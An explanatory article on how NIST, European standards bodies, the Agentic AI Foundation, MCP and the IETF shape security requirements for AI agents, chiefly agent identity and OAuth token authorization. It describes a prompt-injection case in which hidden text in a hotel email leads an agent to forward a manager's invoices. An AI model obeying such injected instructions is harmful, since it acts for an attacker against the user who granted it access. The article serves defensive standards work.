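# Coordination between government standards bodies and industry protocol foundations on AI security requirements

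## Who sets AI security requirements and what such a requirement looks like

A security requirement for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a statement, precise enough to check, of what the system must do or prevent to resist attack. Government standards bodies and protocol foundations write most of these requirements. A government standards body writes technical standards or guidelines. It is either a public body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States, or a private one legally recognised for that purpose, such as CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in Europe. A protocol foundation is a non-profit, funded mostly by member companies, that maintains open specifications and the accompanying software.

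AI agents have led government standards bodies and industry protocol foundations to work on the same security problems. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. For example, an assistant that reads a manager's email, books a trip and files the expense claim needs access to a mailbox, a booking site and an accounts system. That access makes it worth attacking. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker. A hotel's confirmation email might contain an instruction in white type to forward the manager's last ten invoices to a stranger. The agent can carry out this instruction because it has access to the mailbox, whereas a chatbot without tools could at worst repeat it.

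Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for finding and using outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. The owner of a tool runs an MCP server, a program that lists what the tool can do. The AI application contains an MCP client, which reads the list and sends requests. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that without a common protocol, developers need a separate adapter for every pairing of model and tool. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers by December 2025, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted the protocol. MCP uses OAuth for access control, a standard by which a user or system grants software limited access through tokens instead of a shared password. A token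 is a string of characters that the software attaches to its requests, and the service that receives them checks the token to see what its holder may do.

### How government standards bodies make a document

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, and Congress funds it. Its staff take up a subject, often because a law or presidential order directs them to, then write a draft and publish it for comment. Anyone may comment, including foreign companies and protocol foundations, but nobody outside NIST votes, and the staff decide which comments change the text. NIST announced that one such draft, on how to evaluate the extra capability an AI system gives its users, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

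Most of what NIST publishes is voluntary for private companies, and NIST cannot fine anyone. Federal agencies must follow its documents when law or policy requires it. The Secretary of Commerce can make a Federal Information Processing Standard compulsory for agencies, and the White House budget office directs agencies to follow NIST's security guidelines. Agencies then write the same terms into their contracts, so a software company may have to follow a nominally voluntary guideline to sell to the government.

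Within NIST, AI security falls largely to a centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government began turning into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order gives SI the definition that US law already gives artificial intelligence, so the documents cover the same systems as before (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Both terms were still in use on federal websites in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

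NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's description of its own work, gives it two separate jobs in security. The centre and the rest of NIST write guidelines themselves. They also help industry develop voluntary standards, which companies write. Much of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative falls under this second job.

In Europe, an EU regulation recognises three private associations as the Union's standards organisations: CEN for most industries, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. At CEN and CENELEC, national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN send experts to a technical committee. The committee drafts the standard and the national bodies vote on it, with more weight for larger countries. ETSI admits companies as direct members and they write much of the text, but national standards bodies vote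 on a formal European Standard. Membership fees pay for most of this work, along with sales of standards and grants from the European Commission, and employers pay for their experts' time. The resulting standards are also voluntary. If the Commission requested a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and anyone who follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers.

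In the European system, companies can vote on requirements or at least help draft them, while in the American system they can submit comments during a comment period. Both systems use a public procedure in which a government either writes the requirements or commissions them.

### How the Agentic AI Foundation and MCP make one

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP, Block, a payments company, contributed goose, a program for running agents, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a file format for telling coding agents how a software project works. By August 2026 the foundation had added agentgateway, which manages traffic between agents and the systems around them, and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that agents use to find one another and hand over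 tasks. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes the five projects as layers of one system.

The Agentic AI Foundation charges its members by tier. Its published fees apply to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and others pay somewhat more.

| Tier | Dues | Say in the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
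| Gold | $200,000 | The right to nominate for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | The right to nominate people to committees |
| Associate | None; approved non-profit, academic and government bodies only | No vote and no board seat |

Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were the eight Platinum members at the launch. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 190 member organisations in May 2026 and, in a later notice (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), 305 on 22 October. NIST, the US government's standards body, joined as an Associate Member in the quarter before October, so it may take part in the foundation's technical work and propose working groups, but it has no vote.

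The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho criticized the price list in a reply to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, writing that it looked like "a pay for access model" (quoted in Cornejo 2025, *Agentic AI Foundation*). That is a fair description of the Governing Board, where members can buy seats, but the board handles the budget, recruitment and the admission of new projects. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* states that individual projects keep full autonomy over their technical direction, and a security requirement in MCP is a technical matter.

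The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own decision-making hierarchy. Contributors propose changes, Maintainers look after particular areas, and Core Maintainers vote on proposals at a meeting every two weeks. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers. The governance rules reserve no seat for any company, and a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role. According to the proposal that set it up, the structure is meant to prevent any single organisation from taking control of the project.

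How well the rule works is open to doubt. The Core Maintainer group has eight members, including the Lead Maintainers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) lists four of them as employees of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a fifth, Paul Carleton, also works for Anthropic. At least five of the eight people who vote on the protocol therefore work for Platinum members, though no single company employs a majority of those five. The rule has spread influence across several large companies, which was its stated aim, but it has done little to bring in people from outside the industry.

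Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* describes how changes to MCP are made. The proposer writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document with the exact technical text, the reasons for it and its security implications. Any change to how authorization works needs one. A working group must agree to sponsor the proposal, and if none does within 180 days, the Core Maintainers close it as dormant. The proposer must also build a working prototype. The Core Maintainers then accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments. An accepted proposal becomes final once the specification text, a reference implementation and, for changes that another program could observe, a conformance test are complete. A NIST employee could write a proposal under these rules, but nobody would have to sponsor it. Developers must follow the finished text only if they want to call their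 product compatible with MCP.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which wrote OAuth, is an open standards organisation with no dues-paying members and no government backing. Anyone may submit a draft and argue for it on a mailing list, and people take part as individuals. Working group chairs judge whether the group has reached "rough consensus" rather than counting votes, and a steering group reviews the text before publication. Meeting fees, sponsors and the non-profit Internet Society fund the work. IETF standards are also voluntary, but both government guidelines and industry protocols build on them, so much of what NIST's guidelines and MCP have in common comes from the IETF.

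### One requirement in four layers

Nearly everyone who writes about agent security would agree that an agent should act only with authority that an identified person gave it, but this requirement is too general for a programmer to implement. It takes four forms on the way to working software, and a different body normally writes each one.

An AI security requirement starts as a legal duty, which legislatures write in general terms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that handle personal data to protect it with measures appropriate to the risk. In the United States, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes each agency head responsible for security proportionate to the harm a breach would cause. Neither law mentions AI agents or access tokens. If a company's agent opens customer files without authorisation, a regulator or court decides afterwards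 whether the company's measures were good enough.

An organisational control is narrower and specifies what an organisation must have in place. Government standards bodies are used to working at this level. NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes IA-2, which requires an organisation to identify each of its users uniquely and tie that identity to any process acting on the user's behalf. Another control, AC-6, limits users and these processes to the access their tasks need. An AI agent is a process acting on a user's behalf, so both controls fit agents well, although their wording predates today's agents. The controls don't prescribe how an organisation must meet them. An assessor checks them by reading records, interviewing staff and testing systems.

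The means belong to the third layer, the protocol feature, which the IETF and the protocol foundations write. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, explains that in MCP's version the MCP server is the service that needs protection, the client is the software requesting access, and a separate authorization server deals with the user. Suppose the manager's agent needs to file the expense claim. Its client contacts the accounts server, which refuses the request and points the client to the authorization server. The client sends the manager's browser there, with a field naming the accounts server as the intended destination. The manager logs in, sees what access the agent is requesting and approves it. The authorization server then issues a token that is valid only for the accounts server and that should expire soon. The client attaches the token to each request, and the accounts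 server checks every time that the token was meant for it.

Each part of this implements part of the original sentence. The login identifies the person, and the approval screen records what the person granted. Restricting the token to one server prevents the grant from being used on others. For the same reason, the security rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) forbid "token passthrough", in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and passes it on. A server that did so could use the manager's approval with services the manager never saw. The token's short lifetime limits the damage if a thief copies it.

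Specifications show how strict each rule is with capitalised words that the IETF defined in 1997. MUST allows no exceptions, SHOULD allows them for good reason, and MAY makes something optional. MCP uses MUST for the rule that clients name the server a token is for, and SHOULD for the rule that tokens be short-lived.

The conformance test comes last. It is a program that checks whether a product follows the specification. A test of the one-server rule could send the accounts server a token issued for the booking site and record a failure unless the server refused it. For MCP, proposal authors and maintainers write these tests. The Model Context Protocol project now requires any proposal that changes observable behaviour to have a file that lists every MUST and SHOULD in its text and matches each to a check or to a documented reason for having none. The revision of 28 July 2026 was the first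 to require conformance tests, according to the programme of AGNTCon+MCPCon (2026), the foundation's own conference. A software development kit (SDK), the ready-made code from which developers build clients and servers, must pass every test to be in the top tier, and the project may demote it if any test fails continuously for four weeks.

### When two layers disagree

The gap between legal requirements and security controls is the oldest of the gaps and has little to do with AI. A company can implement every control in NIST's catalogue and still lose in a European court, because the court applies the regulation and does not have to defer to the catalogue. A harmonised standard narrows that gap in advance, but only for the laws it covers.

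The gap between control and protocol is wider. IA-2 requires an organisation to know on whose behalf a process acts, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A developer can follow the specification, build a server that asks for no token, and sell it as compatible with MCP. A buyer who assumes that compatibility includes access control may discover the mistake only at the next audit or after a break-in. The option is sensible, since a server that offers public weather data needs no login, but it means that compatibility with the protocol is no evidence that the control is in place.

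Servers that do use authorization still leave part of the control unmet. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* judged all six proposals that tightened MCP's use of OAuth in the July 2026 revision worth having, but found that the specification still did not cover the agent's identity, permission for each request, the passing of authority between agents, or the audit trail. Tigera sells security software and gains if customers worry about such gaps, but Xiong and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of Bologna, reached a similar view. They write that a protocol can describe a tool and how to call it without guaranteeing that a given call is authorised or fits the organisation's policy. They would put the missing checks in the application that runs the agent.

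In the hotel email example, the manager approved the agent's access to the mailbox. When the agent follows the hidden line and tries to forward ten invoices, the client attaches a genuine, unexpired token issued for the right server, and the server accepts it. The protocol feature has worked as designed, but the requirement has failed because no identified person authorised the forwarding. A stricter token, such as one that allowed reading mail but not sending it, would help a little, but it would not separate messages the manager wanted to send from those the attacker wanted to send.

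Long-running tasks also complicate access control. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that OAuth deployments often assume short interactions between a user and an application, whereas an agent's task may run for a long time and need more permissions along the way. MCP's July revision clarifies how clients can obtain refresh tokens, which let software renew its access without asking the user again. These tokens keep long tasks going, but they also let access outlast any single short-lived token, perhaps by weeks. An organisation whose controls require access to end when an employee leaves therefore has to cancel the refresh token too.

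Tests can also drift from the specification. The Model Context Protocol project admits that before the rule changed, tests arrived late or not at all, and sometimes revealed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently. Such differences are dangerous when they affect a security rule. If one SDK rejects a token meant for another server and a second SDK accepts it, an attacker only needs to find a product built on the second.

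A product can still get a perfect test score without meeting every requirement in the specification. Violating a SHOULD produces a warning, not a failure, so a product whose tokens last a year can pass. The tests also can't check some of the strictest rules. For example, clients and servers MUST store tokens securely, but testing the messages between programs doesn't reveal how a program stores anything, and the project's rules allow an exclusion in such cases. When a test conflicts with the specification, the specification prevails and the test is considered faulty. If the parties disagree about what the specification means, either may ask the Core Maintainers for a ruling. That ruling settles the matter for MCP but has no effect on an assessor who works from NIST's controls.

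## How requirements pass between government bodies and protocol foundations

NIST's controls and MCP's specification change through separate procedures, so a requirement in one reaches the other only when someone submits or introduces it there. Industry can submit a requirement to government by answering a request for comments, or to an international standards body by submitting a finished specification. Government can introduce a requirement to industry by sending staff to open working groups or funding open-source work. Government can also write guidelines that require a property without naming a protocol, and publish a vocabulary of attacks for both sides to use.

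### Public comment

A request for information (RFI) is a set of questions that a US agency publishes to collect comments before it writes guidance. The agency alone decides whether to issue one, and nobody outside it can veto the questions or insist on a reply. The main example for agents is NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST's centre for AI standards, then called CAISI, issued it on 8 January and accepted comments until 9 March. NIST promised to post every relevant comment unredacted on a public docket, NIST-2025-0035.

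The RFI contains 24 questions in five groups. NIST asked which threats are unique to agents, which controls work against them and how mature those controls are. It also asked how to assess the security of a particular agent, and how to restrict, monitor or undo what an agent does. The last group covers research, foreign approaches and the areas where government most urgently needs to work with industry. NIST marked nine questions as priorities for commenters short of time, and none of the nine is from the last group.

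NIST limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It asked about risks that come from the machine-learning model, such as prompt injection, hidden backdoors and models that cause harm without any attacker. It set aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as authentication flaws.

The OpenID Foundation, a protocol foundation that maintains login standards built on OAuth, focused on authentication in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). Its threat-modelling group wrote that the most pressing threat is people lending agents their own passwords and tokens. Nobody can then tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. Members described private equity firms whose AI assistants read merger documents under a partner's login, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

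The foundation's main request was that every agent have its own identity, linked to the person or organisation it acts for. It also wanted NIST to set maximum lifetimes for tokens, of minutes for most tasks, because members had found tokens in use that lasted four months. MCP's rule is only that tokens SHOULD be short-lived, so a figure from NIST would be stricter. The foundation also urged NIST to recommend OAuth-based login as a full alternative to API keys, which are fixed secrets that a program sends with each request. OpenAI and Anthropic still required API keys for most direct access to their models.

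The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) describes the foundation's aim as guidance that points to emerging standards without prescriptive mandates. A maximum lifetime in minutes is fairly prescriptive, even in a voluntary guideline. The two positions are consistent if the foundation welcomes precise guidance as long as it isn't compulsory, a common attitude among protocol writers.

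More than 930 organisations and individuals commented, according to docket figures reported by Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest from the Technology Policy Institute, counted just over 80 substantive comments, which is a better guide than the total to how much technical material NIST received. The most common position in the digest was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new one. Trade associations mostly wanted the result to stay voluntary. Japan's national body on the international AI standards committee and California's privacy regulator also filed comments.

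The Agentic AI Foundation is not among the filers that Wallsten and Oh Lam list, but six of its eight Platinum members are: Amazon, Anthropic, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members can also tell NIST about a foundation's internal discussions. The Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* notes that many of the topics it covers also had support in the Agentic AI Foundation's working groups, where the institute is a member. NIST therefore heard some of what the foundation's members think, but from members filing separately, without an agreed position.

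NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) on 18 May, ten weeks after the deadline. It found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats holds back adoption. Commenters also broadly agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

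None of this binds anyone, including NIST. US law requires an agency to respond to significant comments when it makes a binding rule, but not when it issues a request for information, so the influence of comments is hard to trace. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definition of a security incident in its guideline SP 800-61 does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update of SP 800-61 as future work. The companies may have prompted the update, but NIST attributed it to a federal directive and a May workshop with more than 400 participants, and did not mention the docket.

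### Government staff in working groups

Government employees can influence a protocol's text directly by joining the group that writes it. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs US federal agencies to use standards from voluntary bodies where practical, and to help write them when that serves the agency's mission.

At the IETF, a NIST employee follows the same procedure as anyone else, and a working group can decline to adopt the employee's draft. The employee's advantages are being paid to work on one document for years and, often, having expertise that few companies would pay for.

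In the case of BGPsec, a government author could get a security requirement into a standard, but network operators still decided whether to turn it on. Networks on the internet announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and a network can attract traffic meant for someone else by making a false announcement. With BGPsec, each network signs the announcement before passing it on, so that the next network can check the whole path. The first draft dates from 2011, and the IETF published the standard in September 2017. One of its two editors was Kotikalapudi Sriram of NIST. Very few networks use BGPsec. The signatures add to routers' workload, and a path is fully protected only if every network along it takes part. A simpler check, which verifies only that the network at the start of the path has a right to the addresses, is much more widely used.

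For MCP, this channel is open but has been used little. NIST recently joined the Agentic AI Foundation as one of 18 new Associates, which also include SLAC, a physics laboratory funded by the US government.

Membership is different from a formal liaison, in which two bodies agree to name a contact and exchange documents on matters that affect both. The IETF has liaisons with several international standards bodies and publishes the formal letters they exchange, in which either side can request a reply by a set date. NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation do not appear to have a formal liaison. If NIST drafted a guideline that conflicted with the next revision of MCP, no known procedure would require either body to warn the other, and any warning would depend on individuals who follow both.

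### Requiring a property without naming a protocol

A guideline can incorporate a protocol through a normative reference, a citation that makes another document's text part of the guideline's requirements. This is precise, but it ties the guideline to one design and often to one version. A government body can instead describe the property it wants and accept any protocol that has it.

NIST defines phishing resistance in SP 800-63, its guidelines on digital identity. In a typical phishing attack, a user types a password and a one-time code into a copy of a bank's website, and the attacker passes both to the real bank within seconds. The code doesn't help because the user can give it away. NIST calls a login method phishing-resistant if the protocol itself keeps usable secrets from an impostor, whether or not the user notices the deception. It recognises two ways to do this, tying the login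 to the particular encrypted connection or tying it to the verified name of the site.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group founded to replace passwords, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) specified a login protocol that uses the site's name. The W3C completed its part, WebAuthn, in March 2019. When a user registers, their device creates a pair of keys and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a random number, the browser adds the name of the site it is connected to, and the device signs the result with the private key. A fake site has a different name, so the device has no key to use there, and sites reject signatures made for another name.

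NIST could accept FIDO without choosing it over alternatives. The smart cards that federal employees already carried could meet the same requirement through the encrypted connection. This matters for competition as well as security, because requiring a property that only one product has amounts to endorsing that product.

Changes in industry later created pressure to revise the guideline. A FIDO key originally stayed on one device, so a user who lost the device could lose access to the account. In May 2022 Apple, Google and Microsoft announced wider support for passkeys, FIDO credentials that can sync through a cloud account to all of a person's devices. The 2017 edition of SP 800-63 prohibited software that helped users copy such keys between devices, so an agency that followed it had reason to reject synced passkeys, even though they stopped phishing as well as single-device keys did.

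Synced passkeys are copied to a cloud account, so someone who breaks into the account might obtain the keys. NIST addressed this risk in an April 2024 supplement, which accepted synced passkeys at the middle of its three assurance levels if, among other conditions, the cloud service stores the keys only in encrypted form and protects access to them with multi-factor login. At the highest level, NIST still requires a key that cannot leave its hardware. The full revision of SP 800-63, completed in the summer of 2025, kept this division.

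The supplement appeared about two years after the companies' announcement, whereas the two full editions were eight years apart. NIST had been a member of the FIDO Alliance since 2015, so its staff could follow the technology from inside the alliance. But NIST made the decision, and the alliance could not block it. Federal agencies have to follow the resulting guidance for their online services, while it is optional for other organisations.

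No equivalent exists yet for agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam found a consensus among commenters that SP 800-63 is the right foundation but incomplete for agents, and NIST has begun a separate demonstration project on the subject. The OpenID Foundation offers a candidate in its comment. It asks NIST to recognise the need for a "trust distribution framework", a system that would let organisations decide automatically whose agents and tools to trust. The framework would have starting points everyone trusts, signed descriptions of each participant, a way to find and replace keys, limits on what each issuer may vouch for, and checks that work between organisations.

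The foundation then offers its own specification, OpenID Federation, as an example that can meet all five needs. The list may well be sound engineering, but it also closely describes that specification. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever identity design NIST chooses will become the default for every other firm and give its owner a lasting advantage. To avoid this, NIST would need to check that at least one unrelated design could meet the same needs.

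### The Publicly Available Specification route

Some foundations want their specification to become an international standard without handing it to a new committee to rewrite. The Publicly Available Specification (PAS) route allows this at JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

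The foundation first applies for recognition as a submitter, and national standards bodies vote on the application. Once recognised, it submits a finished specification with a report on how the text was developed and who will maintain it. The national bodies then vote on the specification and can attach technical comments, which may lead to changes before publication. The specification passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

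Governments do not necessarily control their national standards body's vote. The American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, holds the American vote, and NIST can only argue its case in the committee that prepares it. In other countries the national body may be closer to the state.

The Joint Development Foundation, which belongs to the Linux Foundation, took this route with OpenChain, a set of requirements for how companies manage open-source licences. In May 2020 it announced that it had been recognised as a submitter and had submitted OpenChain, and ISO and IEC published the text as ISO/IEC 5230 that December. Seven months is quick for an international standard, though the OpenChain project had already spent years writing and testing the specification. In 2023 ISO and IEC published a companion security standard, ISO/IEC 18974, which requires companies to have a process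 for finding and handling known vulnerabilities in open-source components.

Version 2.2.1 of SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became the international standard ISO/IEC 5962 in August 2021. A buyer can use such a list to check whether a product contains a library with a newly discovered flaw. The SPDX project released version 2.3 in 2022 and a redesigned version 3.0 in April 2024. By then, the version that a government could cite as an ISO standard was two releases behind the one developers were being urged to use.

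An ISO/IEC standard is voluntary, but governments can adopt it more easily than a foundation's own specification. Under World Trade Organization rules, members must base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and are suitable, and European standards bodies can adopt an ISO/IEC text as their own. ISO/IEC status may matter less in the United States. In July 2021, the Commerce Department named SPDX as an acceptable format for component lists, a month before ISO and IEC published it. In the same document, the department also accepted a competitor, CycloneDX, which was not an ISO/IEC standard.

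MCP could in principle become an international standard the way OpenChain and SPDX did, since its host, the Agentic AI Foundation, is also part of the Linux Foundation. But this route suits stable specifications. MCP's July 2026 revision changed its authorization rules in six places, and a version submitted before then would have given international status to rules the project was about to tighten.

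### Public money

A government can also pay people to build what it wants in a protocol. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes how NIST divides the work with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. NIST works with developers to find and remove barriers to compatible agent protocols. NSF invests in open-source projects, including those around agent protocols, through its Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems programme.

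NSF issues a public call, applicants propose work, and outside reviewers advise on which proposals to fund. An earlier NSF programme with almost the same name gives an idea of the scale. It offered up to $300,000 for a year of planning and up to $1.5 million over two years to build a lasting organisation around a project. By comparison, a Platinum member pays the Agentic AI Foundation $350,000 a year. A grant of this size could pay for a security review or several engineers, but it would not give NSF much influence over a protocol that the largest technology companies support.

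The terms of a grant bind only the recipient, and a project's maintainers can refuse code that the grant paid for. Grant-funded work can still become common practice. Researchers at New York University developed in-toto with money from NSF and US defence research agencies. The software requires each person or program that handles a piece of software during its production to sign a record of what they did, so that a customer can detect an unauthorised step. It is now a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another part of the Linux Foundation, and other supply-chain security specifications use its record format. NSF's research grants for in-toto came years before the current programme, which has no known comparable result for agent protocols yet. NIST's description of the initiative names no recipient.

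### Shared vocabulary

Two organisations can't compare their requirements if they use different names for the same attack, or one name for two attacks. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), to address this problem for machine learning. The draft has contributing authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-software company ElevenLabs and the UK's AI Security Institute, so government and industry were working together before the public saw the text. Comments are open until 18 December.

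The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, someone who poisons training data acts before the system is in use, whereas the hotel email in the earlier example is used to attack an agent already in use. Knowing the stage helps determine who should fix the problem, since the customer who runs an agent can restrict its access to a mailbox but usually can't inspect the data used to train the model. NIST (2026) highlights the draft's focus on agents and its new index of attacks on them. With the index, other documents can cite a single entry.

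NIST began working on AI security taxonomy and terminology well before today's agents. It published a first draft in October 2019 (NIST, 2019) and another in March 2023, which it left open for comment for almost seven months (Mitchell, 2023, *NIST opens lengthy comment period on developing AI security-related taxonomy and terminology*). The first final edition came out in January 2024, more than four years after the first draft. Updates have since come every year or two, with the next edition published in March 2025.

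A taxonomy imposes no requirements until someone writes one in its terms, such as a contract under which a supplier must test for a listed attack. There is weak evidence that people outside government use NIST's terms. In its comment on the RFI, the OpenID Foundation defers to the 2025 edition on how to make models resist prompt injection, but it was writing to NIST, which had cited the same document in its questions. For attacks on tools and identity, the foundation uses names that security researchers use, such as "rug pull" for a tool that behaves well until users trust it. It also draws on catalogues from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and OWASP, a volunteer security organisation.

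The November draft's terminology also makes it harder to use as a common language. The draft refers to "SI systems" throughout because of the September executive order, while MCP's developers and almost everyone outside the US government write "AI". Careful readers will still understand it, but a foreign standards body that wants to copy an entry will have to change the term first.

### The channels compared

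The durations below come from the examples above and start at different points. For example, OpenChain's seven months are counted from a finished text, while BGPsec's six years include the time spent writing one.

| Channel | Direction | Speed | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Industry to government | About four months from the RFI to NIST's summary | None; NIST chooses what to use |
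| Staff in working groups | Government to protocol body | About six years for BGPsec | Voluntary, like any other IETF standard |
| Required property | Government to industry, with industry's designs prompting revisions | About two years for synced passkeys | Federal agencies must comply; voluntary for others |
| PAS route | Foundation to international standards body | About seven months for OpenChain | Voluntary, but easy for governments to adopt |
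| Public money | Government to open-source projects | Up to two years per grant in the earlier NSF programme | Binds only the recipient |
| Shared vocabulary | Both ways | Over four years to a first edition, then one to two years per update | None until a requirement or contract cites it |

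## Agent identity and authorization: NIST, MCP and the IETF in 2026

The quickest way to let an agent work in someone's mailbox is to give it the password. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026, that people now commonly do this with both work and personal accounts. The logs then show only the owner's name, which is a particular problem in finance and health care, where an organisation may have to prove long afterwards who approved a payment or opened a patient's file.

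Developers who avoid passwords often give the agent an API key instead and leave it in place for months. A key doesn't show who is using it, since anyone who holds it can call the service, and it usually grants access to everything the service offers. NIST adds that keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. Running an agent on an employee's laptop under the employee's own account has similar problems, because the agent can do whatever the employee can and the records name only the employee.

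Companies that answered NIST's January request for information proposed much the same remedy, which is to give each agent its own identity. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among them, along with the OpenID Foundation. Some of the proposals were closely related to the company's own business. Okta, which sells identity software, asked for "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed an agent naming service anchored in domain names. The OpenID Foundation's threat-modelling group was more cautious about what is ready, describing a mismatch between the fine-grained control that users and agents expect and the identity systems that organisations have deployed.

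### How MCP's authorization rules changed

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, had no authorization rules. This did little harm because many early servers ran on the user's own computer, where the operating system already controlled which files a program could open. It became a serious problem once companies began to offer MCP servers over the internet.

In March 2025 the MCP project added rules based on OAuth 2.1, an IETF draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security fixes. The rules favored having each MCP server issue tokens as well as check them. A company with fifty internal tools might then have had to run fifty small login systems beside the one its staff already used. In a critique published that April, Aaron Parecki of Okta, a co-author of OAuth 2.1, argued for separating the two jobs.

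Since the June 2025 revision of MCP, an MCP server only checks tokens, and a separate authorization server, which may be the company's existing login system, issues them. To connect the two, MCP adopted protected resource metadata, a small file in which a server lists the authorization servers it accepts. The revision also required each token to be valid for only one server.

MCP also needed a way for authorization servers to identify unfamiliar clients. Under OAuth, developers traditionally register a client with each authorization server in advance, which is impractical when thousands of clients may connect to thousands of servers. MCP first used automatic registration, which let any program register itself under any name. The November 2025 revision made client ID metadata documents the preferred method. The client's identifier is now a web address on its developer's domain, and the authorization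 server downloads a description of the client from that address. Only someone who controls the domain can change the description. The method is weaker for programs on a user's own computer, because a malicious program there can present a well-known application's address as its own and receive the reply locally.

The July 2026 revision made six further changes to authorization, including the clearer rules on refresh tokens, and kept this basic design.

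MCP's main authorization requirements come from four specifications or drafts of the IETF, a voluntary standards organisation: OAuth 2.1, protected resource metadata, the method for naming a token's destination, and client ID metadata documents. None of the four has a government author. Parecki co-wrote three of them, and Brian Campbell of Ping Identity co-wrote the fourth. MCP adopted these requirements partly through people who were active in both MCP and the IETF, before NIST had published anything specific to agent identity.

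### One tool call, token by token

Suppose the manager's agent needs to file a €412 hotel bill with the accounts server for the first time. Under MCP's current design, the following happens.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The accounts server refuses it and returns the address of its protected resource metadata.
2. The client downloads that file and finds the name of the company's authorization server. It then downloads a second file, from the authorization server, which lists the addresses for logging in and obtaining tokens.
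3. The client generates a long random string, called a verifier, and keeps it secret. It opens the manager's browser at the login page and passes along a hash of the verifier, the permission it wants, the address of the accounts server and its own client identifier. A hash is a short value that anyone can compute from the string but nobody can feasibly turn back into it.
4. The authorization server downloads the client's metadata document and checks that the return address in the request appears there. This prevents an impostor on another website from having the reply sent to itself.
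5. The manager logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code, which works once and expires within minutes.
6. The client sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the hash from step 3. A thief who copied the code out of the browser does not have the verifier and gets nothing. If the two match, the client receives an access token and possibly a refresh token.
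7. The client attaches the access token to the tool call, which contains the tool's name, the amount and the receipt. The accounts server checks who issued the token, whether it has expired, whether it was meant for this server and whether it covers filing expenses. Then it files the claim.

Many access tokens are signed blocks of data that the receiving server can read. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes how such a token represents delegation: one field identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and the server must use both when deciding whether to allow the request. The accounts system can therefore record that the agent filed the claim for the manager, which it could not do if the two shared a password.

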